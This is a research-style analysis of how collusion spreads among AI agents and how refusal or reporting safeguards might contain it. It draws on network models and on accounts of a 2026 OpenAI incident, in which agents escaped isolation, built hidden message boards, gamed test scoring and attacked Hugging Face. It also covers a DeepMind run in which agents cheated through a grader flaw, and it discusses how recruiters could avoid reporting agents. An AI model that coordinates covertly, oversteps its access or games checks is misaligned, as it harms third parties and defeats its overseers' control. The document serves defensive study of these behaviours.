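Most of the calculations so far assume that one contact can recruit an agent. If agents join only after several of their contacts have, a collective is harder to start, and adoption well below 80% could prevent one. But a small group can also sway agents that follow their contacts, and in some experiments a few per cent of the agents converted all the others.

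### Joining after one contact or after several

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

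The two crowds are almost equally willing to riot, so a survey of attitudes could hardly distinguish them. Tests that measure how often a typical agent joins a scheme have the same weakness. One safeguard in the right agent could stop a scheme that would otherwise have reached everyone, and one slightly more compliant agent could let it spread.

In Granovetter's model, everyone can see everyone else. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead places members on a network, where each sees only its own contacts and joins when a certain fraction of them have joined. A lone recruiter can then win over only members with so few contacts that one is a large enough fraction. A scheme that starts with one member spreads widely only if these easily recruited members form a giant component, meaning a connected group that makes up a sizable fraction of the whole network.

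Suppose agents have five contacts on average, connected at random, and join once a fifth of their contacts have. A single member can then recruit only agents with five or fewer contacts. Counting only those agents, the branching factor drops from 5 to about 1.3, and 25% adoption brings it below one. Safeguarded agents limit the spread both by not joining and by counting as contacts that haven't joined.

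Watts also found that in densely connected networks, most attempts failed to spread, but a rare one grew very large, and nothing distinguished it from the others beforehand. A long record of failed schemes would therefore be weak evidence that a network of agents is safe.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, called the two kinds of spread simple and complex contagion. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, can spread from one source. A complex contagion needs at least two separate sources, so hearing from the same source again doesn't count. If one message spreads a simple contagion 20% of the time, five messages from the same sender will spread it 67% of the time, but they will never spread a complex one.

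Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people wait for others to act first. Joining may be worthwhile only if enough people take part, a surprising claim may need confirmation, a risky act may seem acceptable only once friends have done it, and excitement builds in crowds. The first two could easily apply to AI agents. For example, an agent gains little from keeping its prices high unless its rivals do too. However, a recruiter could fake confirmation by using several accounts to pose as separate sources, and one owner could apparently run dozens of accounts on Moltbook.

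### Groups whose members need three links

If each agent stays in a collective only while at least three of its contacts are also members, the largest group that can last is the network's *3-core*. This is the group that remains after repeatedly deleting every agent with fewer than three contacts left, until there are no more to delete. In many networks, this process deletes every agent.

Pittel, Spencer and Wormald, in *Sudden Emergence of a Giant k-Core in a Random Graph*, proved that a large 3-core appears in a random network when the mean degree reaches about 3.35. If agents have five contacts on average and a share *a* of them adopt a safeguard at random, the unsafeguarded agents have 5(1 − a) contacts among themselves. That number falls to 3.35 at 33% adoption, so above 33% no large group of this kind can survive. Simple connection lasts until 80%. For 10,000 agents, the two compare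 as follows:

| Adoption share | Unsafeguarded agents | Largest connected group | Largest group with three links each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 9,930 | 8,500 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 7,840 | 5,300 |
| 30% | 7,000 | 6,760 | 3,200 |
| Just under 33% | 6,700 | 6,430 | 1,800 |
| 34% | 6,600 | 6,320 | None |

The last 1,800 agents drop out almost at once. When one member leaves, each of its contacts loses a link. Any contact that had exactly three links must leave too, so its own contacts each lose a link. Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes showed in *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks* that, close to the threshold, removing a single node can make a vast region of the core collapse.

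The threshold depends heavily on how many links each member needs. If members need only two, it goes back to 80%, because a large 2-core appears at the same mean degree as the giant component. If they need four, a large group can last only if the network's mean degree is at least 5.14, so with five contacts on average none could last even without safeguards.

More contacts make such groups harder to prevent. With ten contacts per agent, a group whose members have three links each survives until about 66% adoption. Hubs also help these groups survive. In *k-core organization of complex networks*, Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes found that in very large networks dominated by hubs, almost every node must be removed before the cores disappear. For the earlier example in which agents have between 4 and 100 contacts, their equations give a threshold of about 76%. This is well below the 94% needed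 to break simple connection, but more than double the 33% figure. On a message board that every agent reads, any four agents without safeguards have three links each.

The 33% figure also assumes that members leave when they lose support, which the agents in Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations didn't do. In those simulations, the less plausible the claim, the wider the gap between the pressure needed to establish it and the pressure needed to keep it going. If members of a collective behave like these agents, 33% adoption could keep a group from forming but wouldn't dissolve an existing one.

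### How AI agents respond to several contacts

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) report a more detailed measurement than Banerjee and Moghaddas's. They told each agent, running a small Mistral model, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and recorded how often the agents shared it too.

Agents responded to both the number and the fraction of their contacts who had shared a post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts had an even chance of sharing once about six or seven of them had shared, while an agent with 152 contacts reached an even chance at 12 to 18. Well-connected agents needed more of their contacts to share, but a much smaller fraction.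 A model like Watts's that uses the same threshold fraction for every agent would overstate how hard these well-connected agents were to recruit.

The post mattered as much as the network. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it supported gun ownership, but at most 23% of the time for each of the other three posts. The same model therefore showed nearly simple contagion for one post and nearly complex contagion for the others. In simulated networks of 1,000 agents with an average of five contacts each, between 6% and 21% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population. If schemes vary as much as posts do, no single adoption threshold will apply to all of them.

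A larger group doesn't always put more pressure on a model to conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would give up their own answer for one that other participants preferred. Every model conformed to some extent, but often no more with ten other participants than with five. Models conformed most readily to answers close to their own. A recruiter might therefore get further with a few helpers and a series of small requests than with a large crowd and one big request.

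Agents that usually need several contacts before joining may occasionally join after one, and if this happens often enough, a scheme can spread through single contacts alone. Centola and Macy found that links between distant parts of a network can hinder complex contagion, since a single link rarely supplies enough sources. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), however, found that these links help contagion when members sometimes join with too little support. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (2024) found that tightly knit networks spread a behaviour further only in a narrow range of conditions, where joining is very unlikely after one contact and very likely after two. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents were in that range, which may explain why the agents' claims spread further in tightly knit networks.

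A single simulated run in *Bias Cascade* (2026) shows how refusals can contain a new behaviour in a clustered network. Two agents started with the behaviour, and 14 others could adopt it. Seven did when links were random, but only four did when links were clustered. In the clustered network, four other agents connected the first adopters' neighbourhood to the rest. They declined, so the agents beyond them never heard of the behaviour. Safeguards in agents that bridge two teams could have the same effect if the teams have no shared board.

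### How a few committed agents can turn the rest

The *critical mass* is the share of committed agents needed to make the rest of a population switch to their choice. Researchers usually measure it with the naming game, in which pairs of agents each choose a word and score points if the words match. Agents remember only their last few rounds, yet whole populations often settle on one word. Researchers then add committed agents that always use a different word, and look for the smallest number that makes everyone else switch.

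Estimates of the critical mass in human groups vary widely. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites 25% from controlled experiments, 30% to 40% from studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership, and 10% from a theoretical model. It adds that a few dozen committed people have sometimes seemed to be enough to change a norm.

The critical mass varies even more in AI populations. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found thresholds from 2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat. Both models come from Meta, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its critical mass. Words that a population would probably have chosen if it had started with no history were also harder to displace. In populations running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this preference was so strong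 that agents using the weaker word switched to the stronger one even with no committed agents present.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured this asymmetry for many pairs of words. In one population running a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could turn the rest from one word to another, but turning them back took more than 63%. Sometimes fewer committed agents were needed if they first moved the population to a third word and then to their target. Fewer than 10% of these two-step routes saved effort overall, but a few achieved a change that no direct attempt could.

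When there were three words and a direct switch was possible, Flint and colleagues could withdraw the committed agents early in 66% to 84% of cases without changing the result.

Population size also changes the result. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint and other researchers ran the naming game with between two agents and a million, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London. Larger populations settled on one word more predictably, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. In one case, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other, so a test with five agents would have missed the change. The study didn't test collusion, but Flint sees no reason why collusion should be immune to such effects.

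In all these populations, every agent could meet every other, but Passaro and colleagues measured critical mass on networks. Their simulated agents chose words using tables from the group-size study, which list how likely each of four models was to choose a word given its recent memory. They ran populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with 11 pairs of words. For the critical-mass tests, they used 10,000 agents that had all settled on one word, and counted a committed group as large enough if it switched the population to the other word in at least half of 200 runs.

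The critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents were placed. The table gives the median for three placements. In the uneven network, agents have between 4 and 100 contacts, as in the earlier example with hubs. In the more even network, most agents have four or five.

| Network | Committed agents at hubs | Placed at random | At poorly connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 3% | 16% | 35% |
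| More even | 6% | 13% | 15% |

On the uneven network, about 300 well-connected agents could therefore have the same effect as 1,600 random ones or 3,500 poorly connected ones. Hubs were never a worse choice than random agents. But the results varied widely around the medians. The mean for hubs was 9%, three times the median, and in 27 conditions at least 95% of agents had to be committed. In 15 others, all with Llama, the original word didn't last even when no agent opposed it.

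Even if the best-connected agents, the hubs, adopt safeguards first, 46% of agents must adopt them to break up a network with this pattern of contacts. Recruiters that control hubs therefore have a large advantage over defenders that try to cut every route. Safeguards at the hubs would at least deny recruiters the best positions, and recruiters working from poorly connected agents would need a far larger group.

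Committed agents could often switch a sparse network to another word more easily than a fully connected one. The next table gives median results for networks in which each agent has four contacts and for populations in which every agent can meet every other. The preferred word is the one the fully connected population tends to choose. Committed agents were placed at random.

| Model | Displacing the preferred word: four contacts | Displacing the preferred word: all connected | Displacing the other word: four contacts | Displacing the other word: all connected |
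|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, a committed group needed fewer members to convert the other agents when agents had few contacts. Safeguards that reduce contacts without splitting the network could therefore make the remaining agents easier to convert. Llama showed the opposite pattern for its preferred word, so this doesn't hold in every case. Agreement also took up to twelve times as long when links were sparse, which would give operators more time to notice a change.

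These percentages come from a very simple task in which agents earned points for matching, both words were equally good, and switching carried no penalty. By contrast, an agent that joins an unauthorised scheme may have to neglect its own work, break a rule or risk being shut down. The models were also older, and all the agents in each population ran the same one. The results are good evidence that position and prior preference can change the critical mass many times over, but they are a poor guide to its exact size in a population of current agents.

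### Safeguarded agents as the committed group

If a committed minority can shift a population to a new convention, safeguarded agents might be able to keep a population to the convention of working independently. They would decline every invitation where other agents could see, and never change their answer. If the medians for the uneven network carried over, 16% adoption at random, or 3% at the hubs, might be enough. Both figures are far below the 33% needed to break up groups with three links each.

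This is an inference that none of these experiments tested. Their committed agents tried to overturn a convention, while safeguarded agents would have to defend one, possibly against a committed group of recruiters. Flint and colleagues suggest that defenders could use tipping to move a population from an undesirable convention to a safer one. But it would matter whether agents drift towards independence or readily abandon it. In the DeepSeek population, overturning a convention that agents drifted towards took more than 63% of agents, while overturning one they readily abandoned took 3%.

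The incentives differ too. An agent in the naming game switches because matching its partners earns points, but an agent that works alone gains nothing when its neighbours also work alone. Their example may not stop it from joining a scheme that helps it finish its task. The written ban in the market experiment failed to overcome this kind of incentive.

Evidence on dissent among AI agents is not encouraging either. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people repeated a group's wrong answer about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% when one other member answered correctly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) repeated the test with 12 language models and seven simulated peers. The models conformed an average of 13.3% of the time without an ally and 14.1% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models conformed slightly less with an ally, while five small and medium-sized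 ones conformed more. A single safeguarded agent is therefore unlikely to help its neighbours resist the group, though a larger number might.

A safeguard's design could also prevent an agent from influencing others. An agent that silently ignores invitations sets no example for other agents to follow. In Vaid's experiment, a quarter of the agents were honest but silent, and cheating still spread among the rest. An agent that cuts all contact with suspected recruits can no longer influence them. The best safeguard for breaking up a network may therefore differ from the best one for setting an example, because setting an example requires agents to stay in contact and decline openly.

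To test this idea directly, researchers could give agents a scheme that really helps with their tasks, plant some agents that recruit for it and others that openly decline, and vary the number and position of each. If a modest share of refusers kept the remaining agents from joining, safeguards would protect even agents that don't have them, including where the network stays connected.

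## What did the OpenAI agents' collective of July 2026 show?

The best-documented agent collective to date formed in July 2026, among agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had tried to keep apart. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated computing environment, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Without any human telling them to, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also without human instruction.

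Most of what outsiders know about the group's structure comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the contents of the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. AI agents did most of the reading and made a number of mistakes, so many counts are approximate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account.

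### How the group grew

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the 898 tasks have no solution (30% to 40%, according to the test's creators), and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass and communicated through an internal service they all shared. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there.

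After three hours, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours, 76 had. Growth then depended heavily on how many agents OpenAI launched, and many more arrived with new batches on 10 and 11 July. Most seem to have found the board while looking for a way around their task, rather than through recruitment by other agents. Its growth therefore can't be used to calculate a reproduction number, the average number of new agents each member brings in.

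If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the board. OpenAI's technical report shows that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do before it had to stop. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones, which make up 22% of the test. Agents with a solvable task or a small reasoning budget mostly had no reason to look for a board or no time to find one, so low participation doesn't show that the other agents resisted it.

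The attack spread differently. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in efforts against Hugging Face. Then one agent reported a first success. Within hours, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours had joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. The jump could be a cascade of the kind Granovetter described, in which each new participant leads another to join. But every agent could read the report of success, so each may have reacted to the report rather than to other agents joining.

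Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not check the labels in detail.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test was scored, or reaching the scoring software | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
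| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

If these labels are roughly right, a safeguard that made agents ignore orders from strangers would have directly affected only about a quarter of them. The others had read about an opportunity that seemed to help with their own task. To keep those agents out of the collective, a safeguard would also have had to stop them from acting on what they read, or from using the board at all.

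### One organiser among several

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser of the early work. It sent hundreds of assignments, accounting for roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July and about 10% over all its active periods. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 15% and 50%.

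The group therefore had two networks. Assignments ran through a branching structure with a few hubs, while the board let every agent read every other agent's posts directly. Shutting down the organiser would have cut many branches of the first network but left the second intact, and other agents could have taken over. The organiser played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated.

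An accident provided something close to an experiment in removing hubs. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them. By early that morning, all eleven agents that an AI model had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on, and by the next day another agent was coordinating them. After a mix-up in which one agent posted under another's name, they began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent an order. The drop in activity can't be attributed to the loss of the coordinators alone, because many ordinary members also stopped and the attack had produced little that helped with the test.

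Some agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks, which is stronger evidence of a shared aim than the price cartel in Anthropic's experiment. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that could end their runs. Several agents crashed or disabled themselves this way. The volunteers often gave up little, because many already believed they had no chance of passing. The agents were also far from acting as a single mind. They overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to pause and, in one case, gave the rest of the group about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

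### How often agents refused

Neither account gives the number of refusals. Since over 90% of the 533 agents took part in the attack, at most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and kept away, and another that continued but decided not to delete or restart anything. OpenAI quotes two more that declined and says a few agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and none alerted a human.

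One objection did change what the group did. An agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. But the agent that objected had also found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face. Because an agent that refused one tactic still led the attack, testing whether agents refuse a single harmful request could badly overstate how often they would stay out of a collective.

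A message from one agent could overcome another's hesitation. In an example from OpenAI, an agent paused because it thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. A second agent, which had no authority to approve this, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated it as authorisation.

Nothing in either account suggests that refusals slowed the attack as a whole. When an agent refuses a task on a board, only that agent's own work is lost, and any other reader can pick up the task, whereas a refusal in a chain of agents can hold up all the work that comes after it.

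### The board that came back

The July board was not the first. OpenAI's two accounts and the outside investigation together give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others start leaving notes the next day |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test whose agents use the board, and let the test continue |
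| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings down the shared service. Engineers rebuild it, which erases the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | By 17:00 (UTC), agents have a new board. At about 23:00, another agent starts the main one without knowing of it |
| 20 July | Staff disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and block the agents' access to the service |

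Engineers rebuilt the service in early July in response to an outage and a security breach. The rebuild cleared the board as a side effect, and the leaders of the response didn't yet know that the board existed. The engineers fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the new service was still shared, many of the tasks were still impossible and the agents still ran the same model. About 20 hours after the first agent in the investigators' records started work, agents were communicating again.

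The model had also learned to look for such channels. OpenAI trained it while the first board existed. A later review of one of the model's training runs found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, rose sharply during training. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents use an approved tool to share a task. Erasing the messages did not remove this tendency, which every new copy of the model carried.

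The agents also left messages elsewhere in the shared service, on outside sites and in datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages within the service, so these other channels were barely used, but they could have replaced the board quickly.

A stored message can also link agents that never run at the same time. Agents launched after 13 July found the old board and adopted its signing system. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain high-level access to the service. A map of which agents are exchanging messages today would not show these links. Wijk and colleagues point out that improvised boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

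This contradicts the assumption that a broken network stays broken. The share of time a group is connected depends on how quickly agents build a channel and how quickly someone closes it. The main board lasted about eleven days. If operators took that long to close each board and agents needed a day to build the next one, the agents would be connected more than 90% of the time. If operators closed each board within three hours, the share would fall to about 11%, and at the July rate of growth each board would have only about 50 members when it closed. Fast closure could therefore make up for a good deal of missing adoption, provided that operators can recognise the boards.

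### Networks that change as a scheme spreads

Researchers call a network adaptive if its links change in response to what spreads along them. The standard model comes from *Epidemic Dynamics on an Adaptive Network* (Gross, D'Lima and Blasius, 2006), in which healthy people drop links to infected people and connect to other healthy people instead. This makes it harder for a disease to take hold, because infected people lose contacts before they can infect them.

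A simple example shows how far this can move the adoption threshold. Suppose an agent that has joined a scheme has five further contacts, takes an average of ten hours to persuade each one, and stays involved for an average of ten hours. For each contact, persuasion and departure are equally likely to come first, so the agent recruits half of the five on average, and R0 is 2.5. If contacts also cut the link after an average of ten hours, each of the three events is equally likely to come first, and the agent recruits only a third of its contacts.

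| What happens to the links | R0 | Adoption needed with a perfect safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| They stay fixed | 2.5 | 60% |
| Contacts cut them after 10 hours on average | 1.7 | 40% |
| Contacts cut them after 2.5 hours on average | 0.8 | None |
| Contacts keep them, and the agent gains five more | 5 | 80% |

In the model of Gross and colleagues, however, avoidance also leaves healthy people tightly connected to one another, because they keep replacing infected contacts with healthy ones. A disease that reaches them can then spread fast. Under a range of conditions, a few cases die out but an already widespread epidemic persists. A level of avoidance that would keep a collective from forming might therefore be too weak to break up an existing one.

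Avoidance and vaccination can also strengthen each other. In *Enhanced vaccine control of epidemics in adaptive networks*, Shaw and Schwartz (2010) found that ending an epidemic at the same rate took up to a hundred times less vaccine when people also avoided infected contacts. This suggests that a safeguard should make agents break off contact with suspected recruiters as well as refuse them, although the agents then lose the chance to set an example.

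The OpenAI agents mostly did the opposite. A few left, but those that found the board tended to stay, start new channels and seek out other agents with the same task. That corresponds to the last row of the table, where the threshold rises. Unless a shared board lets agents block individual accounts, an agent can drop a bad contact only by leaving the board and losing its other contacts there.

### Acting alike without a channel

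About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal model, and some of what looked like coordination needed no messages. Before any board existed in July, many stuck agents had turned to the same shared service. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. Five hours later another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first, and this time the idea spread. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense alone. They suggest that the messages needed little explanation because writer and reader were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, and so shared a lot of context.

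In game theory, a focal point, or Schelling point, is a choice that people converge on without discussing it. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't call each other might both go to the main station at noon. Copies of one model should be unusually good at this. In the Anthropic experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, two agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time. If copies choose hiding places for messages as predictably as they choose names, they could find one another without sending an invitation that a safeguard could block.

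Agents may not even need to communicate to act alike. If 10,000 copies of a model get the same impossible task, and each has a 2% chance of deciding to attack the same website, about 200 will attack it whether or not they can communicate. Their similarity comes from the training they share.

These 200 agents could not divide up the work or build on one another's discoveries. The July group did both, and its sudden turn to Hugging Face came after one agent shared a success. Cutting communication channels therefore limits what copies can achieve together, and better training limits how many of them act at all. Training has the advantage that one developer can change every new copy at once. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which addresses the motive most of the July agents shared.

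The same similarity makes a safeguard's average efficacy harder to interpret. An efficacy of 90% could mean that each copy that would otherwise have joined still has an independent one-in-ten chance of joining, or that all copies resist in nine situations out of ten and all join in the tenth. In that tenth situation the safeguard gives no protection, however many agents have it. Giving agents different models or different safeguards would reduce this risk.

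### What partial adoption might have changed

None of the agents in July had an anti-coordination safeguard, so the case offers no direct comparison between adopters and non-adopters. OpenAI had also switched off many of its ordinary protections to measure the models' full abilities. Afterwards it ran similar tests with the instructions and surrounding software that customers' agents have. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100.

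Suppose, generously, that these protections would have made an agent 100 times less likely to join the board, and that agents decide independently. The number of agents on the board would then have depended on adoption as follows:

| Share of agents with the protections | Agents on the board |
|---|---|
| None | 1,200 |
| 50% | About 610 |
| 90% | About 130 |
| 100% | About 12 |

The group shrinks roughly in proportion to how many agents adopt the safeguards. There is no threshold at which it collapses, because the board still connects the remaining agents. The estimate could easily be too low, because OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, not agents' willingness to join a board where hundreds of others are already reporting progress.

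The estimate could also be too high, because a smaller population takes longer to start a board. Two agents or groups started boards separately within about 26 hours of the tests resuming, an average of one every 13 hours. If only a tenth of the agents had been able to start one, the average wait would have been five or six days, and many agents might have finished before then. Two events are very little to base a rate on, but such a delay would be a benefit of partial adoption that the threshold formula leaves out.

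Several features of the case made a collective unusually likely. One developer ran all the agents, gave them access to a shared service and had trained the main model for persistence and teamwork. Impossible tasks gave many of them the same reason to cooperate. Agents from rival firms with ordinary jobs would have fewer places to meet and less in common. But agents also get stuck on ordinary jobs, and the first note on the first board, in May, came from an agent that was only looking for a missing file.

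## Can a safeguarded minority expose a collective?

Safeguards that make agents refuse to coordinate have to cover most agents before they break up a network. A safeguard that makes agents report recruitment attempts could work if far fewer agents had it. A growing group has to approach many agents, and a single report may be enough to alert someone who can shut the group down.

### The chance of staying hidden

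Suppose a share *a* of agents carry a reporting safeguard, and an approach to one of them leads to an effective report with probability *d*. An effective report is one that somebody reads, believes and acts on. Each approach to a random agent then exposes the group with probability ad. If the approaches are independent, a group that makes *n* of them stays hidden with probability

(1 − ad)^n

With 10% adoption and a *d* of 50%, each approach has a 5% chance of exposing the group. The chance that the group is still hidden after 100 approaches is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the same 10% of agents only refused to join, they would barely break up a network in which agents have five contacts each. The table keeps *d* at 50%.

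| Adoption share | Hidden after 5 approaches | Hidden after 20 | Hidden after 100 | Average approaches up to the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 200 |
| 5% | 88% | 60% | 8% | 40 |
| 10% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 30% | 44% | 4% | Almost 0% | 7 |

The last column is 1/(ad), which doesn't depend on how many agents exist. At 10% adoption, a group that recruits half the unsafeguarded agents it invites would have about ten members when the first report arrives, whether the population is a thousand or a million. Adoption also doesn't have to reach a threshold to have an effect. Doubling it from 5% to 10% halves the expected number of approaches before someone reports the group.

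Reporting does little against very small groups. A pair of agents forms after one successful approach, and at 10% adoption that approach goes unreported 95% of the time.

### When copies stay silent together

An average *d*, like a safeguard's efficacy, can hide failures that all copies of a model share. If all safeguarded agents run one model, a *d* of 50% could mean that they report every approach in half of all situations and none in the other half. With 10% adoption and 100 approaches, the collective's chance of staying hidden is then just over 50% instead of 0.6%. Persuading more developers to adopt the same safeguard would barely reduce it.

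Using different models helps more. If the safeguarded agents are split equally between two models that stay silent independently of each other, the group remains hidden about 25% of the time. With four such models, it remains hidden about 8% of the time. Anderson recommends that monitors run a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family.

The agents' silence in the July 2026 case looks correlated, since none of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board is known to have reported the group. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million.

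Anderson suggests a reason besides the shared model, which is that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Those that found it were therefore probably less willing than average to report it. So the *a* in the formula is the share of reporters among the agents a group reaches, which can be far lower than the share of reporters in the population.

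Models also differ greatly in what they do when they see misconduct. In Vaid's programming tests, an honest agent could report the faulty test instead of cheating to pass it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The instructions told agents to explain any task they couldn't complete, so this result doesn't show whether Claude would have reported the cheating teammate. In a related test, a single accepted cheat in the shared record led 96% of agents running one OpenAI model to cheat and 58% of those running another. These results show that the choice of model can matter more than the number of agents that run it.

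### Recruiters that choose whom to approach

The formula assumes that recruiters can't tell which agents would report them. If they could avoid nine out of ten of those agents, 10% adoption would protect only about as well as 1% adoption, and the collective's chance of staying hidden through 100 approaches would rise from 0.6% to about 61%. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents could identify willing partners from clues in ordinary public discussion, and that monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

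A reporting safeguard should therefore be hard to recognise from outside. Credentials that show which agents carry it would help recruiters avoid them, and so would a standard refusal message. An agent could instead leave the invitation unanswered, as a busy agent might, and send its report privately. Staying silent conflicts with acting as a committed minority, which requires safeguarded agents to decline where others can see. One way to get both effects is to have some agents refuse openly while others report privately.

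### A hundred agents and an unread feedback channel

In a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, agents reported misconduct without anyone telling them to. According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a form that software could check. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and study a library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating, and they had a private channel for complaints to the organisers.

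In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading software, which accepted proofs even when an agent had redefined the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. Other agents found these false proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, all 34 remaining problems counted as solved.

| What the agent did | Agents |
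|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9 |
| Hesitated, then cheated | 5 |
| Opposed the cheating | 24 |
| Never noticed it | 62 |

Of the 38 agents that noticed, 24 opposed the cheating. One confirmed that the method worked, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report. Another alerted other agents privately, asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats and stopped work in protest. Even some agents that cheated sent in technical descriptions of the flaw.

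None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the complaints until the researchers did so after the run, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents also had no way to dispute a false proof or remove it from the library. They sent reports, but *d* in the formula was zero. A human on duty would have had less than half an hour to read the first complaint, check it and stop the run.

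The study is the best evidence that copies of one model don't always stay silent together. However, each agent had its own persona, which may have made their choices more varied. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs.

The rules may explain much of the difference from July. Credit for each problem went to the first agent with an accepted proof, so cheating took credit away from honest agents and gave them a reason to complain. In July, by contrast, all the agents stood to gain if anyone found a way to fool the scoring software. But rivalry also led some agents to start cheating once they saw others taking the remaining problems. At least one opponent also guessed that the researchers were testing its alignment, and agents that suspect a test may behave better than usual.

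### Who reads the reports

*d* is the product of the success rates of several steps. If agents report 80% of approaches, and a person reads 80% of the reports in time and acts on 80% of those, *d* is 51%. If nobody does one of these steps, *d* is zero no matter how well the others are done.

False alarms can take up most of the time an operator spends on reports. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents carry the safeguard, and each of those 1,000 reads 100 messages a day. If they mistake one ordinary message in a thousand for recruitment, they send 100 false reports a day. A group that makes 100 approaches in a week would produce about five genuine reports among 700 false ones. If the operator can investigate only one report in ten, *d* falls from 50% to 5%, and the group's chance of staying hidden rises to 61%.

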